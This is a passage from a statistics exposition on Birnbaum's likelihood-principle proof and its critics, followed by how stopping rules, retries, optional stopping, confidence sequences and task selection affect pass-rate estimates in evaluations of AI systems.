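The next step is to define a statistic that merges these two outcomes. It records only "9 passes, 3 failures" for both of them, and it records the coin and the full result for every other outcome of the mixture. The merged value has probability 137.5θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Given that value, the probability of heads is 110/137.5, or 0.8, whatever θ is. Every other value identifies the outcome exactly, so the statistic is sufficient for θ in the mixture. By the sufficiency principle, the two merged outcomes should lead to the same conclusion.

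It remains to remove the coin, by applying conditionality twice. Heads followed by 9 passes in 12 trials should lead to the same conclusion as the fixed design on its own. Tails followed by a third failure on trial 12 should lead to the same conclusion as the third-failure design on its own. The full chain is

Ev(fixed design, 9 passes in 12) = Ev(mixture, heads and 9 passes in 12) = Ev(mixture, tails and third failure on trial 12) = Ev(third-failure design, third failure on trial 12).

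Conditionality gives the outer equalities, and sufficiency gives the middle one. The argument works for any pair of outcomes with proportional likelihoods. If one likelihood is c times the other, the probability of heads given the merged value is c/(1 + c), which does not depend on θ.

The converse is easier to prove. The likelihood principle implies both of Birnbaum's premises, because outcomes with the same value of a sufficient statistic have proportional likelihoods, and choosing the experiment by a fair coin only halves the likelihood.

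No way of calculating the p-value satisfies both premises here. An analyst who ignores the coin averages over the designs and reports the same p-value, 0.053, for both merged outcomes, as sufficiency requires, but this violates conditionality. An analyst who follows conditionality and takes the coin into account reports 0.073 after heads and 0.033 after tails, which violates sufficiency.

### Mayo's objection

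Mayo argues that the proof reaches its conclusion only by switching between two incompatible instructions about which sampling distribution to use for the same data. The sampling distribution of a statistic gives the probabilities of all the values it could have taken, and frequentists calculate p-values from it. An analyst who treats the merged outcomes as equal has to use the sampling distribution of the mixture, which gives a p-value of 0.053 for both. Conditionality instead requires the distribution of the design that was run, which gives 0.073 or 0.033. If Mayo is right, a frequentist can accept both premises and still report different p-values for the two designs.

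*Statistical Science* published her article with several responses titled *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, including those by Dawid (2014), Bjørnstad (2014), Evans (2014) and Hannig (2014).

Bjørnstad objects to how Mayo describes the merged statistic. In her version, an evaluator who ran the third-failure design would report the matching result of the fixed design, as if the evidence depended on an experiment nobody performed. Bjørnstad points out that the merged value can have any label. In his example, with 3 successes in 12 trials, it could be the proportion 3/12. This answers the complaint about the label but doesn't settle the dispute over sampling distributions, because an unconditional p-value still averages over both designs.

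In his reply, Dawid reads Birnbaum's conditionality principle as an equality that holds in both directions, and Mayo's version as a one-way instruction to use the experiment that was performed. In her *Rejoinder*, Mayo (2014) answers that she uses Birnbaum's own wording, under which one ignores the overall structure of the mixture. She thinks that phrase rules out the calculation that gives 0.053.

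Peña and Berger identify the disagreement most exactly by distinguishing the output of a method, such as a p-value calculated for a stated experiment, from the conclusion a person finally draws. Mayo's conditionality principle is about the conclusion, but her sufficiency principle is about the output. A method that gives 0.053 for both merged outcomes satisfies her sufficiency principle even if nobody bases a conclusion on that figure. Peña and Berger agree that the likelihood principle does not follow from premises defined this way. But both of Birnbaum's premises are about the conclusion, so an analyst who draws different conclusions from 0.073 and 0.033 violates his sufficiency principle.

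The proof is therefore valid given Birnbaum's premises. Mayo shows that frequentists can avoid the result by adopting a weaker sufficiency principle that governs calculations within an experiment but not final conclusions. They must then explain why they draw different conclusions from two outcomes of the same mixture when a sufficient statistic does not distinguish them. Mayo's reason is that the strength of evidence depends on how often the method actually used would mislead.

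Fiducial inference, which goes back to Fisher, is an example of such a position. It derives a probability distribution for the parameter without a prior. Hannig shows that fiducial distributions can satisfy the weak conditionality principle while violating the likelihood principle. By Birnbaum's proof, any method that does this must violate his sufficiency principle for some mixture.

### Restricting the premises

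Others had already tried to block the proof by narrowing one of its premises. In 1975 John Kalbfleisch proposed applying the sufficiency principle only to experiments that are not mixtures. Under his proposal, the analyst must take account of the coin toss before reducing the data to a sufficient statistic for the chosen design, and so cannot merge a result obtained after heads with one obtained after tails, as the proof requires.

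In 1970 James Durbin reversed the order, so that the analyst first reduces the data to a minimal sufficient statistic and may then condition only on something that can be calculated from it. In the example, the merged value does not show how the coin landed, so the analyst may not condition on the coin.

Durbin's restriction can depend on details that seem irrelevant. Suppose the coin lands heads and the system passes 5 of 12 trials, a result with no match under the third-failure design. The analyst still cannot condition on the coin, because a different outcome would have hidden how it landed. If the second design had continued until the thirteenth failure, no result from 12 trials could have had a match. The minimal sufficient statistic would then always reveal how the coin landed, and conditioning would be allowed. It is hard to see why changing a design that nobody used should affect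 the analysis of 5 passes in 12.

Kalbfleisch's restriction fits Cox's example better, but it requires distinguishing mixtures that involve a real random choice from experiments that merely have the same mathematical structure. Evans doubts that conditioning on real choices alone is enough. He points to problems where sensible inference seems to require conditioning even though no physical step in the sampling corresponds to it.

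Birnbaum rejected both proposals for a different reason. By then he wanted to avoid the likelihood principle, and he thought even Durbin's weaker conditionality principle implied too much of it to be compatible with standard frequentist methods. According to Mayo's rejoinder, he raised the same problem with Kalbfleisch's restriction.

In 2015 the philosopher Greg Gandenberger published a new proof of the likelihood principle, designed to avoid these two restrictions. He also defended the argument against the charge that it is fallacious. But he urged caution about using such proofs to argue against frequentist methods, because the principle concerns evidence and a method may have other merits. Bjørnstad similarly holds that the likelihood principle allows the study of how methods perform in repeated use, as long as nobody treats that performance as a sufficient measure of uncertainty about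 the data at hand.

### Evans's analysis

Evans treats each principle as a relation, a set of pairs in which each member is an experiment together with one of its outcomes. The sufficiency relation pairs the two merged outcomes of the mixture with each other, and the conditionality relation pairs each of them with the corresponding design on its own. Neither relation pairs the fixed design with the third-failure design, so Birnbaum's proof connects them through a chain of pairs from both relations.

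Such chains are valid for some relations but not others. If one object weighs the same as a second, and the second weighs the same as a third, then the first weighs the same as the third. But people may be unable to tell one shade of grey from a second, or the second from a third, and still see a clear difference between the first and the third. Evans therefore argues that Birnbaum's proof needs the further assumption that anyone who accepts the two relations must also accept every pair their chains connect. He finds no good reason for a theory of inference to include this assumption.

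His main concern is conditionality in its more general form, which allows conditioning on any ancillary statistic. An ancillary statistic is one whose distribution does not depend on the parameter, as with the coin. An experiment can have several. Peña and Berger discuss an example from a paper that Evans published in 2013, in which the parameter is either 1 or 2 and the outcome is a pair of numbers (U, V):

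| Outcome (U, V) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if θ = 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Probability if θ = 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

U is 1 with probability one third under both values of θ, and V is 1 with probability one half under both, so each is ancillary. The outcome (1, 1) is twice as probable under θ = 1 as under θ = 2, so its maximum-likelihood estimate is 1. If θ really is 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate is right half the time among outcomes with U = 1, but only a third of the time among outcomes with V = 1. Under the general conditionality principle, the full experiment provides the same evidence as each conditional experiment. The two conditional experiments must therefore provide the same evidence as each other, although a frequentist would assign them different error rates.

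Peña and Berger accept that this is a problem for frequentists, who have no obvious reason to prefer one ancillary statistic to the other. But they do not accept that the proof needs an extra assumption. Birnbaum used Ev(E, x) to denote a single conclusion, and equality between conclusions is transitive. Anyone who rejects the last step is therefore rejecting what follows from applying their own principles more than once.

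The logic of this reply is convincing. If conditionality is an equality between conclusions, the likelihood principle follows, so Evans's objection must be to treating it as an equality. Sture Holm and Ole Barndorff-Nielsen developed such an objection in 1985 and 1995. On their view, conditioning refines the evidence instead of leaving it the same. The results of the fixed design and the third-failure design may each refine an outcome of the mixture, but two refinements of the same evidence need not be equal.

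### A proof from conditionality alone

Evans also points out that sufficiency is unnecessary if one accepts conditionality for every ancillary statistic. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, show explicitly how four successive applications of conditionality connect any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods.

For 9 passes and 3 failures, the construction begins by adding two invented outcomes, u and v, to the fixed design. The original outcomes keep a tenth of their probabilities, u has probability (1 − 44θ⁹(1 − θ)³)/2, and v has the remainder. Two events in this enlarged experiment have probabilities that do not depend on θ:

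- The outcome belongs to the original fixed design, with probability 0.1.
- The outcome is either "9 passes in 12" or u, with probability 0.5.

Conditioning on the first event recovers the fixed design. Conditioning on the second leaves an experiment with two possible outcomes, in which "9 passes in 12" has probability 44θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Enlarging the third-failure design so that its original outcomes keep four tenths of their probabilities leads to the same two-outcome experiment. Four applications of conditionality therefore connect the two designs.

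In each enlarged experiment, the probability that both events occur is 22θ⁹(1 − θ)³. This depends on θ, but the joint probability of coin toss results would not, so the two events cannot both be results of coin tosses made before the trials. Someone who conditions only on real random choices can reject this chain. Peña and Berger therefore stress that Birnbaum's original proof still needs the sufficiency principle, because it starts from the weak conditionality principle.

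### What the formalization in Lean certifies

In September 2026, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota released a version of these results checked in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. They wrote the formal proofs with help from the language model GPT-6 Astra and checked for themselves that the formal statements match those in the paper.

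In the formalization, a statistical procedure is anything that assigns a set of conclusions to each experiment and outcome. The certified theorem states that a procedure respects conditionality, in the general sense, if and only if it respects the likelihood principle. All such procedures also respect sufficiency. If the parameter has at least two possible values, some procedures respect sufficiency but not the likelihood principle. The Lean code also includes counterparts of all ten numbered results in Evans's 2013 paper.

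In one certified example, a p-value violates the likelihood principle. Two experiments each have two possible outcomes. The observed outcome has probability 0.1 under one value of θ and 0.2 under the other in the first experiment, and 0.2 and 0.4 in the second. The likelihoods are proportional, but the p-values for the first value of θ are 0.1 and 0.2. This p-value always respects sufficiency, so it must violate conditionality, the other premise of Birnbaum's proof.

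The theorem covers experiments with finitely many outcomes and a parameter with finitely many possible values. The 9-and-3 example meets neither condition, because θ can be any number between 0 and 1 and the third-failure design has no maximum length. Capping the trials at 1,000 and limiting θ to a finite list of values would bring the example within the theorem without changing the probability of a third failure on trial 12. Birnbaum's three-step argument does not depend on these limits.

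Lean cannot check whether the definitions express what people mean by evidence. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota leave open whether conditionality should be an equality between the conclusions of a single procedure, but they note that the rest of the proof follows automatically if it is. The formalization should therefore settle whether this version of the proof contains a logical error, but a frequentist who sees conditioning as a refinement can accept every step that Lean certified and still reject the likelihood principle.

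### Does the strong principle have content of its own?

In *Strong Likelihood Principle*, Vos (2026) challenges the principle itself, setting aside whether the premises imply it. He argues that a likelihood is a function on a family of probability distributions, and that parameter values only label its members. The fixed and third-failure designs have different families of distributions, so their likelihoods have different domains and cannot be proportional. On this reading, the strong principle applies only within one family, where it is the same as the weak principle.

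Vos compares the strong principle to a law that treats 50 Canadian dollars and 50 US dollars as equal because both amounts are "50 dollars". To show that two families can differ despite sharing a parameter, he compares their Fisher information. For the two designs in our example, it is 12/(θ(1 − θ)) and 3/(θ(1 − θ)²):

| θ | Expected trials, third-failure design | Information, fixed design | Information, third-failure design |
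|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 48 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 133 | 333 |

The third-failure design is more informative for good systems because good systems attempt more tasks before failing three times. A test that divides the slope of the log-likelihood by the square root of the Fisher information therefore gives different results for the two designs. At θ = 0.5 the slope is 12 for both, but the standardised value is 2.4 for the third-failure design and 1.7 for the other.

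These calculations are correct, but they do not refute the likelihood principle. Its supporters accept that the designs differ before anyone collects data, but claim that the difference is irrelevant once the outcome is known. The currency analogy is also weak, because Canadian and US dollars are different quantities with the same name, whereas θ is the same quantity in both designs, the probability that this system passes a trial.

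Vos's definition does not block Birnbaum's proof either. The mixture is a single experiment with a single family of distributions, so even the weak principle equates the two merged outcomes. To avoid the conclusion, Vos would have to reject conditionality, which compares a mixture with one of its components, and these have different families. He would then need another justification for using the precision of the instrument actually chosen in Cox's example. Vos suggests that "parameter principle" would be a more accurate name, since the dispute is about whether a shared parameter is enough to make two results comparable.

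### Birnbaum's later doubts

Birnbaum later rejected the likelihood principle, as Mayo recounts in her rejoinder. In 1962 he was already concerned about applying conditionality to hypothetical mixtures. By 1968 he considered the likelihood principle plausible only when the parameter has two possible values, chosen in advance. In 1975 he called it a "monster" that had resulted from stating conditionality as an unqualified equivalence.

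His main reason was that likelihoods can mislead with high probability. This risk is limited when there are only two possible values, θ₁ and θ₂. The outcomes that are at least k times as probable under θ₂ as under θ₁ have a total probability of at most 1/k under θ₁, because their total probability under θ₂ is at most 1. If θ₁ is true, a likelihood ratio of 100 or more in favour of θ₂ will therefore occur at most 1% of the time, whatever the sampling plan.

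The limit disappears when the evaluator can choose the alternative after seeing the data. Suppose a system either picks one of 100 possible answers at random or always gives the same answer, and the evaluator has not specified which answer that would be. If the system picks at random and gives answer 37, that result is 100 times as probable under the hypothesis that it always gives answer 37 as under random choice. The same holds for any other answer, so whenever the system picks at random, the evaluator will find a likelihood ratio of 100 for a false hypothesis.

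A Bayesian can accept the likelihood principle without being misled by this result. If random choice has prior probability 1/2 and each of the 100 fixed answers has 1/200, then random choice still has probability 1/2 after a single answer, because the prior probability of a fixed answer is divided among the 100 alternatives. Birnbaum did not want to rely on priors, so he needed another way to avoid being misled.

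Birnbaum proposed the confidence concept, under which a concept of evidence is plausible only if it rarely yields strong evidence for one hypothesis over another when the other is true, and does so much more often when the first is true. This ties evidence to the procedure's error rates, which depend on the sampling plan. Birnbaum died at 53 without developing the idea into a full theory.

Birnbaum's change of mind does not show that his proof contains an error. Someone who accepts a proof but finds its conclusion unacceptable has a reason to reject one of its premises, and Birnbaum rejected the unrestricted form of conditionality.

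### What a report needs to include

If the likelihood principle holds, the likelihood function contains all the evidence about the parameter within the model. For independent trials with a common pass probability θ, it is then enough to report 9 passes and 3 failures. The evidence about θ is the same whether the evaluator planned to stop after 12 trials or at the third failure.

If the principle fails, the report must also include the sampling plan. A reader who sees only "9 of 12" cannot tell whether the p-value is 0.073 or 0.033. Unbiased estimates and reference priors also depend on the plan. For these two kinds of plan, the difference in p-values shrinks as the number of trials grows. With 60 passes and 40 failures, the p-values are 0.028 for 100 planned trials and 0.022 for a plan to stop at the fortieth failure.

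An evaluator can write a good report without taking a side on the likelihood principle. Stating the planned number of trials or the stopping rule takes one sentence. Readers who reject the principle need this information to calculate an error rate, and the rest can ignore it when they estimate θ.

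## Stopping rules that depend on the results

Evaluators often use the results so far to decide how many more trials to run. They retry failed tasks, stop once a result looks clear, or extend a run that looks ambiguous. If these decisions depend only on recorded outcomes, the likelihood for the pass probability θ has the same shape as if the number of trials had been fixed in advance. But the decisions can still bias the pass rate, lower the coverage of confidence intervals, and raise the rate of false positives.

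### Why the likelihood keeps its shape

Suppose the trials are independent with a common θ, and after each one the evaluator continues with a probability that depends only on the outcomes so far. For most rules this probability is 0 or 1. Let c₁ be the probability of continuing after the first outcome, c₂ the probability after the first two, and so on. A record of n trials with s passes then has probability

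θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ × c₁c₂…cₙ₋₁(1 − cₙ).

The c's depend on the outcomes but not on θ, so by the factorization theorem s and n are together sufficient, as they were for both plans in the example of 9 passes and 3 failures.

When the stopping rule depends on the results, the number of trials is part of the evidence. If an evaluator retries a task until it passes, s is always 1, and only n provides information about θ. The possible orders of the outcomes are also not equally likely. Under this rule, one pass in four attempts must be three fails followed by a pass. An evaluator who uses the order to test for independence must therefore compare the record with the orders that the stopping rule allows.

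### Retrying until the first pass

Suppose θ is 0.5 and the evaluator retries each task until the system passes it. Half of the tasks take one attempt and have a pass rate of 1, a quarter take two and have a pass rate of 1/2, and an eighth take three and have a pass rate of 1/3. The expected pass rate per task is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/3 + … = ln 2, or about 0.69.

This is too high because a task that passes by luck on the first attempt counts as much in the average as one that takes six.

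Dividing total passes by total attempts corrects the weighting. Each task takes two attempts on average, so 1,000 tasks take about 2,000 attempts and the pooled rate is close to 0.5. More generally, Abraham Wald, who founded sequential analysis in the 1940s, proved that if stopping depends only on the outcomes so far, the expected number of passes is θ times the expected number of trials. A small bias remains when there are few tasks. With ten tasks, the pooled rate averages about 0.525.

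Pooling works only if the tasks are equally hard. If θ is 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.1 on the rest, the hard tasks take ten attempts each on average and dominate the total:

| Summary | θ = 0.5 on every task | θ = 0.9 on half, 0.1 on half |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate per task | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Total passes ÷ total attempts, many tasks | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Pass rate on first attempts only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

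The first attempts give an unbiased estimate of the average θ in both cases. To analyse how θ varies between tasks, the evaluator needs the number of attempts on each one.

Many reports state only whether the system solved each task. If one system solves ten tasks in 12 attempts and another solves them in 30, both have "solved 10 of 10". With unlimited retries, every task that is not impossible is eventually solved, so "solved" shows only that θ is above zero. If the evaluator stops at five attempts per task, the share of solved tasks estimates pass@5, which is useful if readers know the limit. But a solved-or-not label retains only about 42% of the Fisher information in the number of attempts when θ is 0.5, and about 0.2% when θ is 0.9, because nearly every task is then solved within five attempts.

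### Repeated looks at the results

Statisticians call it optional stopping when researchers look at the results to decide whether to collect more data. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether θ differs from 0.5, tests this after every batch of trials at the 0.05 level, and stops at the first significant result. If θ is exactly 0.5, a single test gives a false positive about 5% of the time, but each further test is another chance of one. In 1969 Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the total risk for normally distributed data and equally spaced looks:

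| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% |
| 100 | 37.4% |

The risk of a false positive grows more slowly than it would for separate experiments (five independent tests would give 23%), because each look includes the data from earlier ones. With unlimited looks, it still reaches 100%. Suppose the evaluator waits after each look until the new trials outnumber the old ones by 100 to 1. The old trials then hardly affect the next test, so its result is nearly independent of earlier ones and has close to a 5% chance of being a false positive. Fourteen such looks would give at least one false positive about half the time, and an endless series would be certain to. The number of trials soon becomes impractical, so certainty is only a theoretical limit, but an evaluator can easily take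 100 looks at a dashboard that updates after every batch.

Confidence intervals have the same problem, because a 95% interval that excludes 0.5 corresponds to a significant test. If an evaluator stops at the first interval that excludes 0.5, coverage at θ = 0.5 is about 81% with up to ten looks and 63% with up to 100.

Waiting for a narrow interval isn't always safe either. Suppose an evaluator runs at least five trials and stops once the normal interval is narrower than 0.1. A system with θ = 0.9 has a 59% chance of passing all five, which shrinks the interval to a single point at 100% and ends the evaluation. Coverage therefore can't exceed 41%.

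An evaluator who plans repeated tests in advance can control the overall false-positive rate by using a stricter threshold for each one. Stuart Pocock showed in 1977 that five equally spaced tests, each at a level of about 0.016, have a combined false-positive rate of 5%.

### Are intentions evidence?

Under the likelihood principle, the evidence about θ is the same whichever rule ended the trials. Leonard Savage recalled in 1962 that he had thought this plainly wrong when George Barnard explained it to him ten years earlier, but could now hardly believe anyone resisted it. In 1976, Dennis Lindley and Lawrence Phillips used the 9-and-3 example and objected that p-values depend on what the experimenter would have done. James Berger and Robert Wolpert set out the general argument in *The Likelihood Principle* (1988).

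The case for ignoring the stopping rule is persuasive when only the evaluators' plans differ. Suppose two evaluators run a test together. One plans to stop after 100 trials, and the other plans to stop at the first significant result or after 100 trials, whichever comes first. If the first significant result comes on trial 100, both stop there. They have the same log of the same system, yet a standard analysis gives them different p-values. It is hard to see how the second evaluator's unused option to stop earlier could be evidence about the system.

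Armitage, who designed sequential medical trials, put the opposing case to Savage with an example about a normal mean. In a version for pass/fail results, an evaluator starts with a uniform prior on θ and stops when the 95% Bayesian interval excludes 0.5. If θ is 0.5 and the number of trials is unlimited, the evaluator is certain to stop eventually. The calculation then assigns at least 95% probability to a range that excludes the true value, and the evaluator knew beforehand that this would happen.

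Mayo argues that a result like this is poor evidence because the procedure would have produced it whether or not the claim was true. On her view, the stopping rule is part of the test rather than a private thought, and an evaluator can write it down in advance. Her argument is especially strong for published evaluations, because a developer who profits from a high score often decides when to stop, and readers need some protection from that choice.

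Bayesians reply that the uniform prior was a bad choice because it gives the exact value 0.5 a probability of zero. Anyone who thinks the true value could be exactly 0.5 should not use it. Giving 0.5 a positive prior probability limits how often the evidence can be misleading.

### How often a Bayes factor misleads

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, with unknown parameters averaged over a prior. Take θ = 0.5 as the null hypothesis and a uniform distribution over θ as the alternative. The Bayes factor against the null is

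B = 2ⁿ / [(n + 1)C(n, s)].

B is 0.91 for 60 passes in 100 trials, a pass rate two standard errors above 0.5, so the data barely distinguish the hypotheses. B is 0.09 for 5,100 passes in 10,000 trials, which is also two standard errors above 0.5, and this favours the null by about 11 to 1. The pass rate must be about 3.2 standard errors from 0.5 to reach B = 20 after 100 trials, and about 3.8 after 10,000. This distance keeps growing with the number of trials, so checking the results more times does not make a high B inevitable.

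The exact limit comes from comparing B to a gambler's money. B starts at 1. After s passes in n trials, the alternative predicts another pass with probability q = (s + 1)/(n + 2). A pass multiplies B by 2q and a fail multiplies it by 2(1 − q). If θ is 0.5, the average multiplier is

0.5 × 2q + 0.5 × 2(1 − q) = 1,

so the game is fair. Suppose many gamblers play it and each quits on reaching an amount c. Their average holding can't rise above 1, and everyone who reached c holds at least c, so at most a fraction 1/c of them can have done so. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. If θ is 0.5, the chance that B ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator looks.

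Birnbaum's bound limits how often a likelihood ratio can mislead at the end of an experiment, while Ville's limits how often it can mislead at any point during the experiment. However, *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) points out that a Bayes factor satisfies Ville's bound only under the null hypothesis averaged over its prior. If the null contains several values of θ, the bound may fail for some of them.

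For some values of θ, misleading evidence can be certain. Suppose the question is whether θ is above 0.5, with a uniform prior on each side. In a large sample, the Bayes factor for "above" against "at most 0.5" reaches 20 when the pass rate is about 1.7 standard errors above 0.5. If θ is exactly 0.5, "above" is false, but an evaluator who can keep sampling and checking without limit is certain to reach a Bayes factor of 20 eventually. Averaged over all values from 0 to 0.5, the risk of this is still at most 5%, because it is small for values well below 0.5.

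de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, examine a related defence of optional stopping. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated 40,000 experiments, half from a null hypothesis and half from an alternative whose parameter he drew from its prior. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The calculated odds were correct. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 10 to 1 for the alternative, for instance, about ten came from the alternative for every one from the null.

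De Heide and Grünwald confirm the result but question how widely it applies. It assumes that parameters are drawn from the analyst's prior, but researchers often use default priors that don't represent anyone's beliefs. With such a prior, the odds can be wrong for a particular parameter value, and optional stopping can make the error worse. If a default prior depends on the design, the Bayes factor also changes with the sampling plan. They argue that analysts can fully ignore the stopping rule only if their priors represent their beliefs fairly well, to the point that they would accept bets based on them.

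### Confidence sequences

The gambling argument also works for someone who doesn't believe the prior. An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that starts at 1, is never negative and does not grow on average if the hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality applies to every e-process. If the hypothesis contains several values of θ, the measure must not grow on average under any of them, so the Bayes factor that failed above is not an e-process.

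A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, that all contain the true value with a stated joint probability. To build one, an evaluator has the gambler play a separate game against every candidate value m, replacing 2ⁿ in the formula for B with 1/[mˢ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ˢ]. The interval after n trials consists of the values against which the gambler holds less than 20. The game against the true θ is fair, so the gambler's holdings in it ever reach 20 with probability at most 5%. Every interval therefore contains the true θ with joint probability at least 95%, and the evaluator may stop after any trial for any reason that doesn't depend on future outcomes.

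This freedom makes the interval wider. For 60 passes in 100 trials, the interval in the sequence runs from 0.44 to 0.75, while Wilson's interval for a fixed number of trials runs from 0.50 to 0.69. At the same pass rate, the sequence's interval takes about 300 trials to become as narrow as Wilson's is at 100.

Confidence sequences bring the two sides together on one practical matter. Their guarantee holds for every stopping rule, so a reader who cares about error rates no longer needs to know which one the evaluator used. The reader also doesn't need to share the uniform prior in the numerator, because it affects only the interval's width and not the guarantee. But a frequentist who knows that the evaluator fixed the number of trials at 100 in advance can still use the narrower interval, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior would report almost the same narrow interval under any plan. The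 two sides still disagree about whether the plan should change the conclusion.

### Sequential evaluation of language models

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) takes the Bayesian position that the posterior distribution does not depend on the stopping rule. Pilditch cites this principle to justify the stopping rule in his software, which the UK AI Security Institute released as optstop. The software fits a hierarchical model as results arrive and stops the evaluation once the 97% interval for the evaluated model's performance is narrow enough or has almost stopped narrowing.

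Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most of them with 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. He ran all the trials and noted where the software would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, with an average of 73% for pass-or-fail scores. The scores at the stopping point differed from those for the full set of trials by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

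These comparisons show that stopping early changed the scores little, but the full runs may have given inaccurate estimates of the underlying pass probability. In a separate simulation, nominal 94% intervals from the pass-or-fail model contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to the limited sample size and stresses that the software guarantees an interval's width but not its coverage. When the estimated pass rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop, since a few more trials might reveal a rare success.

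The order of the tasks matters too. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks with θ = 0.9 followed by 500 with θ = 0.3. An evaluator who waits for a 95% interval narrower than 0.1 would typically stop after about 140 trials and report 90%, although the average across all 1,000 tasks is 60%. Pilditch therefore recommends shuffling the tasks, which the evaluation framework he uses does not do by default.

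Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, instead construct confidence sequences for benchmark accuracy. Their method uses older models' results to predict how likely a new model is to pass each task. It uses these predictions to bet against each candidate accuracy, and discards a candidate when the winnings from betting against it reach 20. Poor predictions make the intervals shrink more slowly but do not invalidate them. The predictions can also guide the choice of the next task, although choosing uniformly at random often worked about as well.

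The method was tested on simulated models facing 500 questions, with testing stopped when the interval was narrower than a target between 0.05 and 0.15. Curves show the average number of questions needed for each target. The number of questions saved varied with the type of model and was smaller when the new model differed more from the older ones. No version of the method was best in every case.

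Observed coverage was mostly at or near the intended 95%, and Hsu and Shekhar attribute the few lower values to chance. However, the tests with learned predictions used only 16 runs per setting, and a method with 90% coverage would have no misses in 16 independent runs about 19% of the time. The program they ran also checks only a grid of candidate values, a shortcut they warn is not valid in general. The proof for the full method is therefore stronger support for the guarantee than these simulations are.

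If a benchmark is small, a narrow interval for accuracy on it gives little information about accuracy on the wider population of tasks. *CELEUS* (2026) divides the permitted error between estimating performance on the available tasks and generalising from them to that population. Its intervals shrink towards a single value only if the pool of tasks grows along with the number of trials.

Developers who update a model often need a decision more than an estimate. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, test whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance, and stop collecting human labels when the answer is clear. Their method runs four betting tests at once and requires winnings of 40 instead of 20 to reject a hypothesis. Whatever the true change, the method can decide wrongly only by rejecting one of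 two true hypotheses. The risk of rejecting each is at most 2.5%, so the total risk of a wrong decision is at most 5%. In their simulations and on two datasets, the method needed fewer labels than the alternatives they tried.

### Stopping for an unrecorded reason

All the results so far assume that stopping depends on recorded outcomes, or on something unrelated to θ such as the end of the working day. The likelihood changes if the evaluator stops because of evidence about θ that is not recorded.

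Suppose an evaluator watches an agent work, sees the fifth attempt going wrong, and ends the evaluation before the grader scores it. The log contains four passes and no fails, so the likelihood appears to be θ⁴, where θ is the agent's probability of passing, and it is highest at θ = 1. If the evaluator always stops at the first sign of failure and is always right about it, the correct likelihood is θ⁴(1 − θ), which is highest at θ = 0.8. The factor for stopping depends on θ, so the recorded passes and trials give the right likelihood only if the reader also knows why the evaluation ended.

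A time limit can have the same effect even if nobody looks at the results during the run. Suppose a pass takes one hour, a fail takes three, and θ is 0.5. The evaluator gives each task three hours of repeated attempts and discards any attempt still running at the end. Only fails can be unfinished, so the log omits some fails but no passes. Over many tasks, total passes divided by total recorded attempts tends to 0.64 instead of 0.5.

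Bayesians and frequentists agree that such an analysis is wrong, because it uses the wrong likelihood. In both examples, the evaluator can correct the likelihood by logging the unfinished attempt and scoring it as a fail. The first log then has four passes in five trials, and the pooled rate under the time limit returns to 0.5.

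## Tasks and prompts chosen in the light of earlier results

Evaluators use earlier results to decide when to stop and what to test next. For example, they drop tasks that a system always passes, or try more versions of a prompt that caused a failure. Such choices can save many trials, but they change what the pooled pass rate measures. If the choices depend only on recorded data, separate counts for each kind of task keep all the evidence about the pass probabilities, though simple averages of those counts can still be biased.

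### One system, three pass rates

Suppose a benchmark has easy tasks, which a system passes 90% of the time, and hard tasks, which it passes 10% of the time. The expected result of 100 trials depends on how the evaluator divides them:

| Easy trials | Hard trials | Easy passes | Hard passes | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 9 | 18% |
| 90 | 10 | 81 | 1 | 82% |

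An evaluator looking for weaknesses will stop running easy tasks after a few passes and report a pass rate of about 18%. Another evaluator who wants many successful transcripts may end up with a rate near 82% for the same system.

Reporting the counts for each type removes the discrepancy. The pass rates are 90% on easy tasks (9 of 10 trials) and 10% on hard ones (9 of 90), and readers can combine these in whatever proportions they need. Equal weights give 50%, while a company whose work is 80% easy tasks would expect 74%. The division of trials then affects only the precision. The standard error of the equally weighted average is 0.05 with 10 easy and 90 hard trials, and 0.03 with an even split.

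### Ignorable selection

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analyst can ignore the process that left data incomplete. In an evaluation, the missing data are the outcomes of trials that the evaluator could have run but did not. Rubin gives two conditions for likelihood-based analyses, including Bayesian ones. First, the data must be "missing at random", meaning that, given the recorded values, the probability of the observed pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. Second, the parameters of the selection process must be distinct from those of the data, so that how the evaluator chooses tasks gives no further information about the system. Statisticians call the selection ignorable when both conditions hold.

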